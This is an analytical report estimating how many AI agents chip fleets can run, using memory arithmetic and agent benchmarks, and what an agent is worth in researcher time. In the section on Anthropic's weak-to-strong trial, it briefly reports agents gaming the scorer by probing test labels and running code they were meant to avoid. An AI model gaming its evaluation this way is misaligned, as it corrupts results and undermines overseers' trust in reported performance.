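Dean used this approach for the agents in *AI 2027*. He imagined an inference chip that a leading AI company might design for itself by 2027, with 17.8 terabytes (TB) of fast memory, a reading speed of 720 TB a second, and the computing speed of 100 H100s. The model has the equivalent of 10 trillion active parameters and takes up 5 TB at half a byte per parameter. Setting aside another 1.8 TB for other uses left 11 TB for KV caches. That was enough for 440 sessions averaging 20,000 tokens each, so 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies of the model. To write one token for each session, a chip reads the 5 TB of parameters and the 11 TB of caches, which it can do 45 times a second.

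At the other extreme, Dean spread each instance of the model over ten chips and gave it only ten sessions. The ten chips read 5.3 TB for each token at a combined 7,200 TB a second, so each session gets about 1,350 tokens a second. But 1,000 chips hold only 100 such instances, which serve 1,000 sessions in total.

His forecast for early 2027 lies between these extremes, with 300,000 copies each running at 230 tokens a second on about 4,000 chips in total. The formulas give the same figures if each instance of the model uses four chips and serves 300 sessions. Each step then reads 12.5 TB (5 TB of parameters and 7.5 TB of caches), which four chips can do about 230 times a second.

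| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Copies per H100e | Total tokens per second per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies, 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 45 | 4.4 | 198 |
| Highest speed, 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 1,350 | 0.01 | 14 |
| Forecast for early 2027, 4,000 chips | 300,000 | 230 | 0.75 | 173 |

Compared with the slowest arrangement, the forecast has about a sixth as many copies per H100e, but each copy runs five times faster and the chips still produce 87% as many tokens. A developer could therefore make its agents much faster while losing little total output, until the groups of sessions become so small that the chips spend most of their time reading the model's parameters. Two developers with the same chips could report numbers of agents that differ by a factor of six, even though their agents produce about the same amount of text in total.

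Dean gives the model 250 layers, each storing a key and a value of 50,000 numbers for every token. At half a byte per number, a session of 20,000 tokens would take up 250 gigabytes (GB), and a chip would have room for 44 sessions. In a footnote, Dean multiplies the cache by 0.1 to allow for grouped-query attention, a design in which several of the model's attention heads, the parts that look back at earlier text, share one set of keys and values. With ten heads to a set, each session takes up 25 GB and a chip has room for 440. Without this saving, the same chips would run only 44,000 copies, so the headline number depends heavily on a detail of the model's design that developers rarely publish.

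Actual models have since compressed their caches further. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found in *AgentX* that eight of Nvidia's B300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, could keep the caches for about 43 million tokens in fast memory. The eight chips have about 2.3 TB of fast memory in total, so each token takes up at most 54 kilobytes, compared with 1.25 megabytes in Dean's example. The difference is partly because Dean's model is much larger, and partly because DeepSeek's models store one compressed record per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for each head.

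Sessions have also become longer than Dean assumed. At the median of 142,000 tokens in SemiAnalysis's collection, his model would need 178 GB per session, and each chip would have room for 62. At DeepSeek's 54 kilobytes per token, the same session would take less than 8 GB. For DeepSeek, better compression has more than made up for the longer sessions, but outsiders can't tell whether the same is true for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

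Dean warned that he hadn't fully accounted for the time chips spend sending data to each other, which would matter most at the highest speeds. He also left out the work of reading new input and based his estimate on a forecast chip.

### Replaying recorded sessions on real machines

Since 2026, two public benchmarks have measured how many agents a machine can serve. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched the first, AA-AgentPerf, in June of that year. To make the test sessions, the company had three open models fix problems in public software projects and recorded every step, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Sessions have up to 200 turns, and input averages about 27,000 tokens per turn but can reach 131,000. Output is much shorter, with a median of about 150 tokens per turn, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*.

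Each simulated agent replays a recorded session. It sends the input for a turn, waits for the machine's reply, pauses to simulate the time a tool would have taken, and sends the next input. The pauses last up to five seconds, with a median of about one. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the company found the maximum number of agents by doubling the number until the machine missed its targets, then searching between the last two values. To pass, the machine had to generate text at the target speed or faster in at least three quarters of requests and start its reply in time in 95% of them.

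The launch results were for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia's technical blog reports them for the older H200 chip and for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer chips. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, adds results for two other chips.

| System | Agents per megawatt | Agents per chip | Who prepared the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 61,354 | 57.5 | Nvidia |
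| Nvidia B300 | 21,053 | not given | Nvidia |
| AMD MI355X | 3,551 | not given | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia H200 | 2,594 | 1.4 | Artificial Analysis |

The gap between the GB300 and the H200 is partly due to differences in tuning. Nvidia submitted tuned configurations for its own newer systems, while Artificial Analysis built the H200's configuration and warned that it might have more room for improvement. Software matters a great deal in these tests. Quilici and colleagues report that one change to how the serving program SGLang schedules work raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's output by 141% on the same hardware, although the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

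Memory explains much of the rest. An H200 server has eight chips with about 1.1 TB of fast memory between them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up at least 0.8 TB of it, so little is left for KV caches. The model has 49 billion active parameters, so if computing speed were the only limit, an H200 chip at 10% utilisation should generate about 2,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 68 agents at 30 tokens a second each, but the benchmark measured 1.4 agents per chip. The same calculation for the GB300 gives about 170 agents per chip, three times the measured number.

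Artificial Analysis's figures per megawatt overstate how many agents a data centre could serve, because they count only the power that the chips and their memory draw. Its figures for agents per chip and per megawatt imply that each GB300 drew about 940 watts and each H200 about 540. Epoch AI's estimates for comparable chips, which include a share of the power for server and network equipment, are 2,090 and 1,450 watts. At those wattages, a megawatt supports about 27,500 agents on the GB300 and about 970 on the H200, less than half the published numbers.

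The agents' speed is also unclear. Nvidia's technical blog gives speed levels of 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second and lists the GB300's result under 30. Artificial Analysis's launch article gives levels of 20, 60 and 180, and a post on Nvidia's company blog compares the chips at 20 and 60. The *Infrastructure Bottleneck* post lists the 61,354 agents under 20. If 20 is correct and the chips' total output stayed the same at a higher speed, a GB300 would serve about 38 agents at 30 tokens a second rather than 57.5.

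Artificial Analysis has since changed its main result to the total number of tokens a machine processes at each output speed, so later results aren't directly comparable with the launch figures.

### Longer sessions on the same chips

SemiAnalysis released the other benchmark, AgentX, in August 2026. Its staff recorded more than 8,000 of their own sessions with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The sessions cost over $3 million in total, and the benchmark uses 393 of them. To protect privacy, SemiAnalysis replaced the text with synthetic tokens that keep the original lengths and repetitions, so the machine can reuse its cache as it would with the real sessions.

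The sessions are longer and messier than those in AA-AgentPerf. The median pause between turns is 3.84 seconds, and about 10% last more than a minute, probably because the agent is waiting for a person. In 44% of the sessions, the main agent starts subagents, which are separate sessions that handle part of the task. AgentX counts the main agent and its subagents as one client, as SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains, so a test with 50 clients can have more than 50 sessions running at once.

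vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used open-source program for running models, published its best AgentX results for three large open models at more than 50 tokens a second. The speeds in the table are ones that the machine met or exceeded about 90% of the time.

| Model | Total parameters | Chips | Clients | Clients per chip | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 12 GB300 | 256 | 21 | 58 |
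| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 2 B300 | 24 | 12 | 74 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 16 GB300 | 48 | 3 | 63 |

Kimi K3 has less than twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but a GB300 served only a seventh as many clients with it. MiniMax M3, the smallest of the three, also served fewer clients per chip than DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it ran on a different chip and at a higher speed. A guess about the size of a secret model therefore isn't enough to determine how many agents it can serve.

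The DeepSeek result also tests Epoch AI's assumptions. Each GB300 processed 83,000 tokens a second, including input tokens read from the cache. If the cache supplied 96% of them, the chip computed the other 3,300. At 98 billion operations per token, that is about 6% of the chip's 8-bit peak speed, assuming a GB300 equals about 2.5 H100e, as the earlier GB200 does. This is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 5% to 30%.

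Even with the right utilisation, an estimate will be wrong if it uses the wrong number of tokens per agent. Dividing 3,300 by the agents' speed of 58 tokens a second would give 57 agents per chip, but the chip served only 21. Each client used about 156 computed tokens a second on average, because the chip also had to process new input, including the subagents' input.

### How context, speed and waiting change the count

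AA-AgentPerf measured 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per GB300, and AgentX measured 21. The AgentX sessions were several times longer, its agents ran two to three times faster, and the two tests used different software, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

The effect of session length is clearer in tests that Quilici and colleagues ran on eight-chip machines under heavy load. The B300 has 50% more fast memory than the B200, but it could keep almost twice as many tokens in cache (43 million against 22 million) because the model's parameters take up the same space on both. The B300 machine served 384 clients and found 91% of their input in fast memory. The B200 machine served 196 clients, found only 73% there, and had to fetch nearly 20% from the server's slower main memory. At those client counts, both machines had room for about 112,000 tokens per client. If clients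 averaged 500,000 tokens each, the B300 machine's fast memory would hold only 86 clients' caches.

Moving a cache to slower memory and reloading it later takes less time than deleting and recomputing it. Quilici and colleagues report that an AMD system took about 0.32 seconds to reload a 32,000-token cache from main memory, compared with about 2.5 seconds to recompute it. A developer can therefore run more agents than fit in its fast memory, but with longer delays between turns.

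A developer can partly choose how fast its agents run. A person watching an agent work wants quick replies, but a research agent working overnight can run slowly. Quilici and colleagues suggest that very long-running agents can use the settings at which chips produce the most tokens, even though users would find the delays unacceptable. A developer that wants many agents can use those settings, but each agent will take longer to finish its task.

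Speed also affects how much better new chips appear to be. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack, processes up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt on AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia made the measurement itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. According to Nvidia's technical post on the result, the factor of 30 applies at 160 tokens a second for each user. The advantage is probably smaller at slower speeds, where the GB300 can serve many more sessions.

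Short waits for tools modestly increase the number of agents the chips can serve. An AgentX agent takes about eight seconds to write 444 tokens at 58 a second, and the median wait is about four seconds, so it spends about two thirds of its time writing. The chips could then serve up to 1.5 agents for each one writing at a given moment. With AA-AgentPerf's shorter pauses and 150 tokens at 30 a second, the factor is 1.2. These estimates use medians and leave out the time the machine takes to read the input.

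A research agent may wait an hour for the results of an experiment, much longer than the pauses in the benchmarks. AA-AgentPerf's pauses last at most five seconds, and AgentX caps gaps at five minutes. A developer that uses the chips for other agents during the longer waits could keep many more sessions open than the benchmarks suggest, but the waiting sessions wouldn't count as concurrent agents.

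### Agents per H100e

Dividing each result by the H100e of the chips puts the estimates on one scale, again counting a GB300 as about 2.5 H100e.

| Basis of the estimate | Model | Tokens per second for each agent | Agents per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, Epoch AI's inputs | GPT-5, size guessed | 30 | 15 (range 8–80) |
| Training run, Dean's inputs | 2 trillion parameters | 30 | 2.4 |
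| Memory, Dean's most copies | 10 trillion parameters | 45 | 4.4 |
| Memory, Dean's forecast for early 2027 | 10 trillion parameters | 230 | 0.75 |
| AA-AgentPerf, GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 or 30 | 23 |
| AA-AgentPerf, H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 or 30 | 1.4 |
| AgentX, GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58 | 8.4 |
| AgentX, GB300 | Kimi K3 | 63 | 1.2 |

The two AA-AgentPerf rows have the same model and targets but differ by a factor of 16, partly because H100e doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips. An outsider therefore needs to know which chips the developer has, as well as how many.

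For the most advanced models, the Kimi K3 row is probably the closest public comparison. Quilici and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 are in the same size range as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Anthropic hasn't published its models' sizes. The figure of 1.2 agents per H100e was measured with one open-source program and agents running at a fairly high speed. A developer could run more agents on the same chips by using software built for its own model, running the agents more slowly, or giving routine tasks to a smaller model.

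## What one agent is worth in researcher time

Suppose a developer runs 200,000 agents for eight hours and each writes 30 tokens a second. Published estimates of how many tokens match a researcher's working day range from 240,000 to 8 million. By the lowest estimate, the agents would do the work of about 700,000 researchers that day, and by the highest, about 20,000. Analysts base these estimates on different things, such as how fast people think or how many tokens a model spends on a test problem. None holds for research in general, because an agent's worth depends on the task.

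### A rate for each kind of task

For one kind of task, the exchange rate is a ratio:

researcher-equivalents per agent = hours a researcher needs ÷ hours the agent needs

An agent that takes two hours to fix a bug that would take a researcher eight is worth four researchers while it fixes similar bugs, assuming the quality of the work is the same. It is worth nothing on tasks it can't do, no matter how long it runs.

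Averaging an agent's worth across tasks hides the tasks it can't do. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code, at which the agent is worth four researchers, and the other half deciding what to test, which the agent can't do. On average the agent is worth two researchers, but it would never finish the week's work, which two researchers would finish in half a week.

Estimates of the ratio vary widely. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on the same tasks from several occupations and found that the agents needed 88.6% less time, making them almost nine times as fast. A personal blog post, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, puts agents at 10 to 100 times human output on code and documents, but no faster than people when they must use the menus and buttons of ordinary office software. The post's multiples are rough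 guesses, but the contrast is plausible because an agent that can send commands directly to a program avoids many slow steps on a screen.

The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on the finances of construction projects, the hardest tasks for agents were some that people find quick, such as deciding when to hold back a payment. None of the three agents tested could do them reliably. The test had few tasks at each level of difficulty, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about any rate based on human hours.

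### METR's tasks and the tokens they use

METR has skilled people and models attempt the same software tasks. Its best-known measure, a model's time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to Anthropic, the time horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

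A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model itself may finish in one hour or run overnight. An analyst can therefore use the horizon to judge which tasks an exchange rate can cover, but also needs the agent's time or token use to calculate the rate.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour, and multiplied by eight to get 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a working day. This assumes that a day-long task uses as many tokens as eight one-hour tasks. It could well use more, because the agent has more to keep track of and more chances to go wrong.

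Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used a different test, RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems. Models wrote about 500,000 tokens on it in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues counted that output as one researcher's working day. They divided the 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI can generate by 500,000 and got 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million.

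The eight hours in that calculation are the agent's running time, so the 500,000 tokens match a researcher's day only if the agent achieves as much in eight hours as an expert does. Chan and colleagues allow for differences with a tenfold margin in each direction. Their 20 million is an estimate of what OpenAI's chips could support if AI systems with the research skill of human experts existed and took about as much compute to run as today's systems.

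### Thinking speed, brains and prices

The simplest rate is the roughly 240,000 tokens that a person thinks in a working day. It requires no test of the model, but only because it assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth the same as a token of human thought. Epoch AI gives translation as a counterexample, because GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a human translator does.

Another approach compares computation instead of tokens. Epoch AI cites a figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the human brain. The chips that OpenAI used for inference in 2025 could do about 10²⁵ operations a day, which matches roughly 100,000 brains working around the clock. If each brain works only eight hours a day, as in the token-based rates, the same chips match about 350,000 workers. Nobody knows the brain's figure precisely, and the comparison also assumes that a model uses its operations as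 efficiently as a brain does.

Agents and researchers can also be compared by price. Epoch AI calculated that an hour of a software engineer's debugging costs $50 to $100, and the same work by GPT-5 costs $1 to $10. On RE-Bench, an eight-hour agent run cost about $123, while the human experts received about $1,855 on average, according to the benchmark's creators, whom the blogger caseymilkweed quotes in *Compute as People*. The agent's run cost about a fifteenth as much as the expert, but that ratio is a poor measure of their relative value unless the two results were equally good.

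caseymilkweed went on to convert prices into chips. In METR's study, about $80 of model use appeared to match 13 hours of human labour, or $6 an hour. This was about half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud, so the blog counts half an hour of H100 time as one hour of expert work. But the result depends on what an H100 costs to rent. At $2 an hour, $6 buys three hours of H100 time, and each chip is worth a sixth as many people. The $6 also includes the seller's profit, which pushes the error the other way.

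The table applies each rate to Epoch AI's median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for the chips it thought OpenAI was using for inference in 2025. The last column shows how much researcher time one agent is worth if it writes 30 tokens a second for eight hours, or 864,000 tokens.

| Basis of the rate | One researcher's working day | Workers on OpenAI's inference chips | Researcher-equivalents per agent-workday |
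|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 79 million | 3.6 |
| RE-Bench output | 500,000 tokens | 38 million | 1.7 |
| METR tasks | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million | 0.1–1.1 |
| Price, converted to H100 time | 4–24 H100-hours | 0.5–2.9 million | depends on agents per chip |
| Operations of a brain | 3 × 10¹⁹ operations | 350,000 | depends on agents per chip |

The third column already includes the factor of three for running around the clock, and the last column doesn't.

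### How Epoch AI reached 7 million

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers combines two rows of the table. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives almost 80 million workers, but Epoch AI didn't rely on this calculation alone because the two kinds of token may not be equivalent. Dividing instead by the number of tokens GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. The estimate of 7 million is the median of a mixture of the two approaches.

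The median lies close to the middle of the METR range, so thinking speed mainly affects the top of the interval. Dividing the highest estimate of 100 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 tokens per worker gives over 400 million workers, somewhat above the published upper limit of around 300 million. Dividing the lowest estimate of 10 trillion by 8 million gives 1.25 million workers. The published lower limit is 400,000, so the simulation must also allow for values outside the ranges that Epoch AI names.

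Epoch AI describes the brain-based figure of 100,000 workers as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger. A factor of 500 would require an estimate of about 50 million workers, which doesn't appear in its calculation. If the brain-based figure also assumes an eight-hour workday, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 20. That is still large, and it shows how much the estimate depends on whether one counts tokens or operations.

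Epoch AI says the 7 million figure applies only to tasks that AI systems could already do, and warns that these systems can't replace 7 million employees. For scale, it estimates that the frontier laboratories employ around 10,000 people in total.

### Which tokens to count

A token-based rate also depends on whether it counts the text that agents read. The agents on RE-Bench used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per run. Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens by the output tokens alone gives 38 million workers, and dividing by the total gives about 640,000. The smaller figure is wrong if the 19 trillion counts only what the model writes, as Epoch AI's figure does. The larger figure is too high because it leaves out the chip time needed to process new input.

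Research projects show the same gap. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) had teams of agents carry out research on finance papers, with a median of about 88 agents per paper. In ten runs the study sampled, the median paper took 1.29 million output tokens, but 126 million tokens including what the agents reread from the cache. Dividing a developer's output tokens by the larger number would underestimate its workforce about a hundredfold.

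In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), agents ran whole studies with human participants. The paper reports a single total of 32.5 million tokens per study. The agents took about 17 hours, excluding data collection, and the paper says that people typically need weeks to months. If that means three weeks to three months, a researcher's day is worth about 0.5 to 2.2 million tokens. This range overlaps the one from METR's tasks, but that may be a coincidence, because the total probably includes many input tokens.

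### Agents that are fast and agents that fail

On a task that consists of reading and writing, an agent that works ten times as fast as a person is worth ten researchers. It may be worth more if the task has ten steps that each take a person a day and depend on the step before. Ten people can't divide up those steps, but the agent can finish them all in a day.

Much AI research consists of waiting for experiments. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks researching neural network design. Roughly 90% of that time went on training runs and waiting for chips, and only 10% on the agent's own activity. An agent ten times as fast would have cut the project from ten weeks to 9.1. A developer could give the agent other projects while it waits, but those would need more compute for experiments. A person also spent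 one to two hours on each active day monitoring the agent and getting it unstuck.

An agent that finishes half its tasks seems to be worth half as much as one that finishes them all. This holds if a failure is obvious, for example because a program doesn't run, and the only cost is another attempt. If someone has to check the work, the person's time comes off the total:

researcher time saved per attempt = success rate × hours the task would take − hours spent checking

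If an agent succeeds half the time at a task that would take a researcher eight hours, and the researcher spends two hours checking each attempt, each attempt saves two hours on average. If checking takes four hours, the agent saves no time, no matter how fast or cheap it is. Agents are often fast but unreliable on research tasks. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of multi-step research work, human experts needed about 39 hours for the whole set and the models needed 7 to 26 hours, but some agents used very large numbers of tokens and still had low success rates.

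OpenAI's data suggest that successful tasks need human attention too. The company says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It used another AI system to classify its researchers' agent sessions by outcome and by how long a person would have needed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

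OpenAI didn't publish how long the interventions took. If each took the researcher five minutes, the agent still did nearly all the work. If the researcher had to spend two hours understanding what had gone wrong, the agent saved only four hours on a six-hour task. The figures also leave out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably include many of the open-ended ones, where success is hardest to judge.

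OpenAI's spending is a check on the price-based rate. By mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. At Epoch AI's rate of $1 to $10 per hour of human work, this would buy 60 to 600 hours a day, or the labour of 7 to 75 extra colleagues. OpenAI claims much less, saying that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI used GPT-5's price, and newer models cost more per token. But a rate based on short debugging tasks also seems to overstate what agents contribute over a researcher's whole day.

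### Nine agents and two researchers

Anthropic ran the most favourable published trial of research agents in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers used two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller, weaker model labelled training examples, often wrongly, and the stronger model learned from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered. Zero means the stronger model did no better than the weaker one, and one means it did as well as it would have after training on correct labels.

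In Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, each in its own isolated environment, and shared results on a common forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, for tokens and model training.

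At $143.61 an hour, the engineer's wage METR assumed in its comparison, 112 hours of the two researchers' time would have cost about $16,000. The agents therefore cost about as much as the people and recovered four times as much of the gap. The experiment still doesn't show how much researcher time an agent is worth, because the researchers never reached 0.97. They might have needed another month, or they might never have got there with the methods they were tuning. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the existing methods and a scoring system that people had worked hard to make difficult to cheat.

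Some agents cheated by changing the answer to one test question at a time and watching the score to work out the correct label. On coding problems, some ran the code to see whether it worked, although they were supposed to learn this from the weak model's labels. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the 800 hours don't include the time they spent finding and understanding them.

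The best method held up fairly well on new data. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, with the coding score still double the human baseline. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' top methods in Anthropic's own training system, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspected that its implementation was at fault, but a method that works only on small models is worth much less to a developer than one would expect from the 0.97 result.

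A thousand agents may be worth less than a thousand researchers, because copies of one model share its habits and blind spots. When Wen and colleagues gave all nine agents in the trial the same open instructions, most of them soon converged on a few kinds of idea. Giving each agent a different starting direction prevented this and produced a higher final score in less time.

If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n agents' judgments is as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents' judgments. Averaging the judgments of a thousand agents is therefore about as accurate as averaging those of two independent agents if the correlation is 0.5, or ten if it is 0.1.

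The formula applies when the agents all answer the same question. A thousand copies that each fix a different bug do a thousand times as much work as one, even if they share a weakness. An automatic score also helps, because it exposes shared mistakes and because only one idea in a thousand has to be good. Without a score, agreement between the copies can look like confirmation when they have all made the same error.

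### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

A trial without an automatic score had a very different result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives differ from its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full web access. One author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

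Both rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and writing that was very hard to understand. A reviewer of the second paper pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable text. Of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

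Most of the failures were errors of judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, after small tests, and when their own AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, they added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so more tokens would probably not have helped.

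These agents were worth weeks of researcher time if we add up the engineering tasks, but nothing if we count publishable papers. Both answers are reasonable, and a developer might prefer the first because its own staff can supply the judgement and use agents for the rest.

The evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers were also co-authors of the evaluation. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the evaluation's lead authors disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Most of the same problems appeared when the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, so a badly chosen model or tool is unlikely to explain the result. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities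 in frontier AI research.

### Work that people could not or would not do

Converting agents' work into researcher time also fails at the other extreme, where agents do what no researcher could. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. It estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program run four times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast on average. Converting that result into researcher time would require knowing how long a person would take to match it, and perhaps no one ever would. Epoch AI treats its worker count as a lower bound on AI's economic effects partly because AI systems will also do tasks that no human can.

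People could do other kinds of work, but nobody would pay them to. In the same month, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the fixes took Claude the whole month, it did the work of 48 engineers. But Anthropic wouldn't have assigned 48 engineers to that problem, and it gives long-postponed clean-up as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have happened. That figure fairly measures the labour but overstates its value to the company, which had tolerated the errors.

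### Gradable work and the choice of what to study

Agents do best on tasks that a computer can grade. An agent can see from its score that an attempt has failed and try again without asking anyone. Checking takes almost no human time, so a developer with more chips can run more attempts. Experimenters can also measure how much researcher time an agent is worth on these tasks, by timing how long a person and an agent each take to reach the same score. Estimates from these tasks are therefore both the highest and the best documented, and applying them to the rest of research exaggerates what agents are worth.

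Choosing what to study has no comparable point at which it is finished. A research director may settle on a direction in a ten-minute conversation or after months of reading, and the time spent is a poor guide to whether the choice was good. The result is known only after someone has done the research, and usually nobody finds out how the rejected directions would have turned out. So no one can say how much agent time matches a day of this work, which leaves its researcher-equivalent undefined.

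Anthropic has tested a smaller version of the same skill. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's step had been a strong one, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test doesn't measure hours, and it covers only the choice of a next step, which is much easier than choosing a project. OpenAI's own classification also suggests that agents have a limited role in directing research, since high-level planning accounts for a minimal share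 of what its researchers' agents write.

Agents might avoid the need to choose ideas well by trying everything. Wen and colleagues suggest that on their problem, variety may matter more than taste, the sense of which ideas are promising. This works when each attempt takes little compute, as theirs did, with training runs of under two hours. On a large model, every bad idea an agent tries uses experiment compute that a better choice would have saved.

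A reliable AI reviewer could also make it possible to grade more research. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS trial found many of the same flaws as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so the trial can't show whether the agents' reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything.

How much this matters depends on how much of AI research is open-ended. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental. It says that researchers make a model larger, see what breaks and fix it, and that big new ideas arrive years apart. If so, most of the work is the kind agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research, and write that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on it.

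## A worked ceiling and the agent numbers laboratories report

The calculation below uses OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 because their number is among the best known. It first assumes that every agent runs DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model in AA-AgentPerf's launch results. OpenAI's own models are probably larger, so a later step uses a larger model.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to concurrent agents

OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. AA-AgentPerf measures agents per megawatt using only the power drawn by the accelerators (the AI chips and their memory), so the calculation needs the accelerators' share of the 1.9 GW.

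One way to estimate that share is from the chips' power ratings. Nvidia rates the chip in a GB200 system at up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI puts the chip together with its share of the server and network at 2,090 watts, so the chip accounts for about 57% of the power, or about 1,100 MW of the 1.9 GW. The H200 served 2,594 agents per megawatt and the GB300 served 61,354, so the whole fleet could run between 2.9 million agents at the H200's rate and 67 million at the GB300's.

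Both ends of the range are too high, because the chips in the benchmark drew less than their rated power. At the roughly 940 watts a GB300 drew, 1,100 MW would run 1.17 million of them, but 1.9 GW can power only about 910,000 along with the rest of their equipment. The accelerators' share should therefore be based on the power they drew in the test, 45% of the total for the GB300 and 37% for the H200.

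OpenAI's real fleet was a mix of old and new chips. Epoch AI's median estimates are 1,950 MW and 1.74 million H100e. If the fleet had only two kinds of chip, about 820,000 older ones and 370,000 newer ones would match both numbers. The middle column comes from applying Nvidia's figures of 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300 to that mix.

| Step | Low: only H200s | Middle: old and new chips | High: only GB300s |
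|---|---|---|---|
| Power for servers and networks | 1,950 MW | 1,950 MW | 1,950 MW |
| Accelerators' share | 37% | 40% | 45% |
| Accelerators' power | 726 MW | 784 MW | 874 MW |
| Agents per megawatt of accelerator power | 2,594 | 28,300 | 61,354 |
| Concurrent agents, whole fleet | 1.9 million | 22 million | 54 million |

In the middle column, the newer chips are less than a third of the fleet but run about 95% of the agents. The total number of agents therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI was replacing its chips. Moving another 10% of the power from old chips to new ones would add about 5 million agents.

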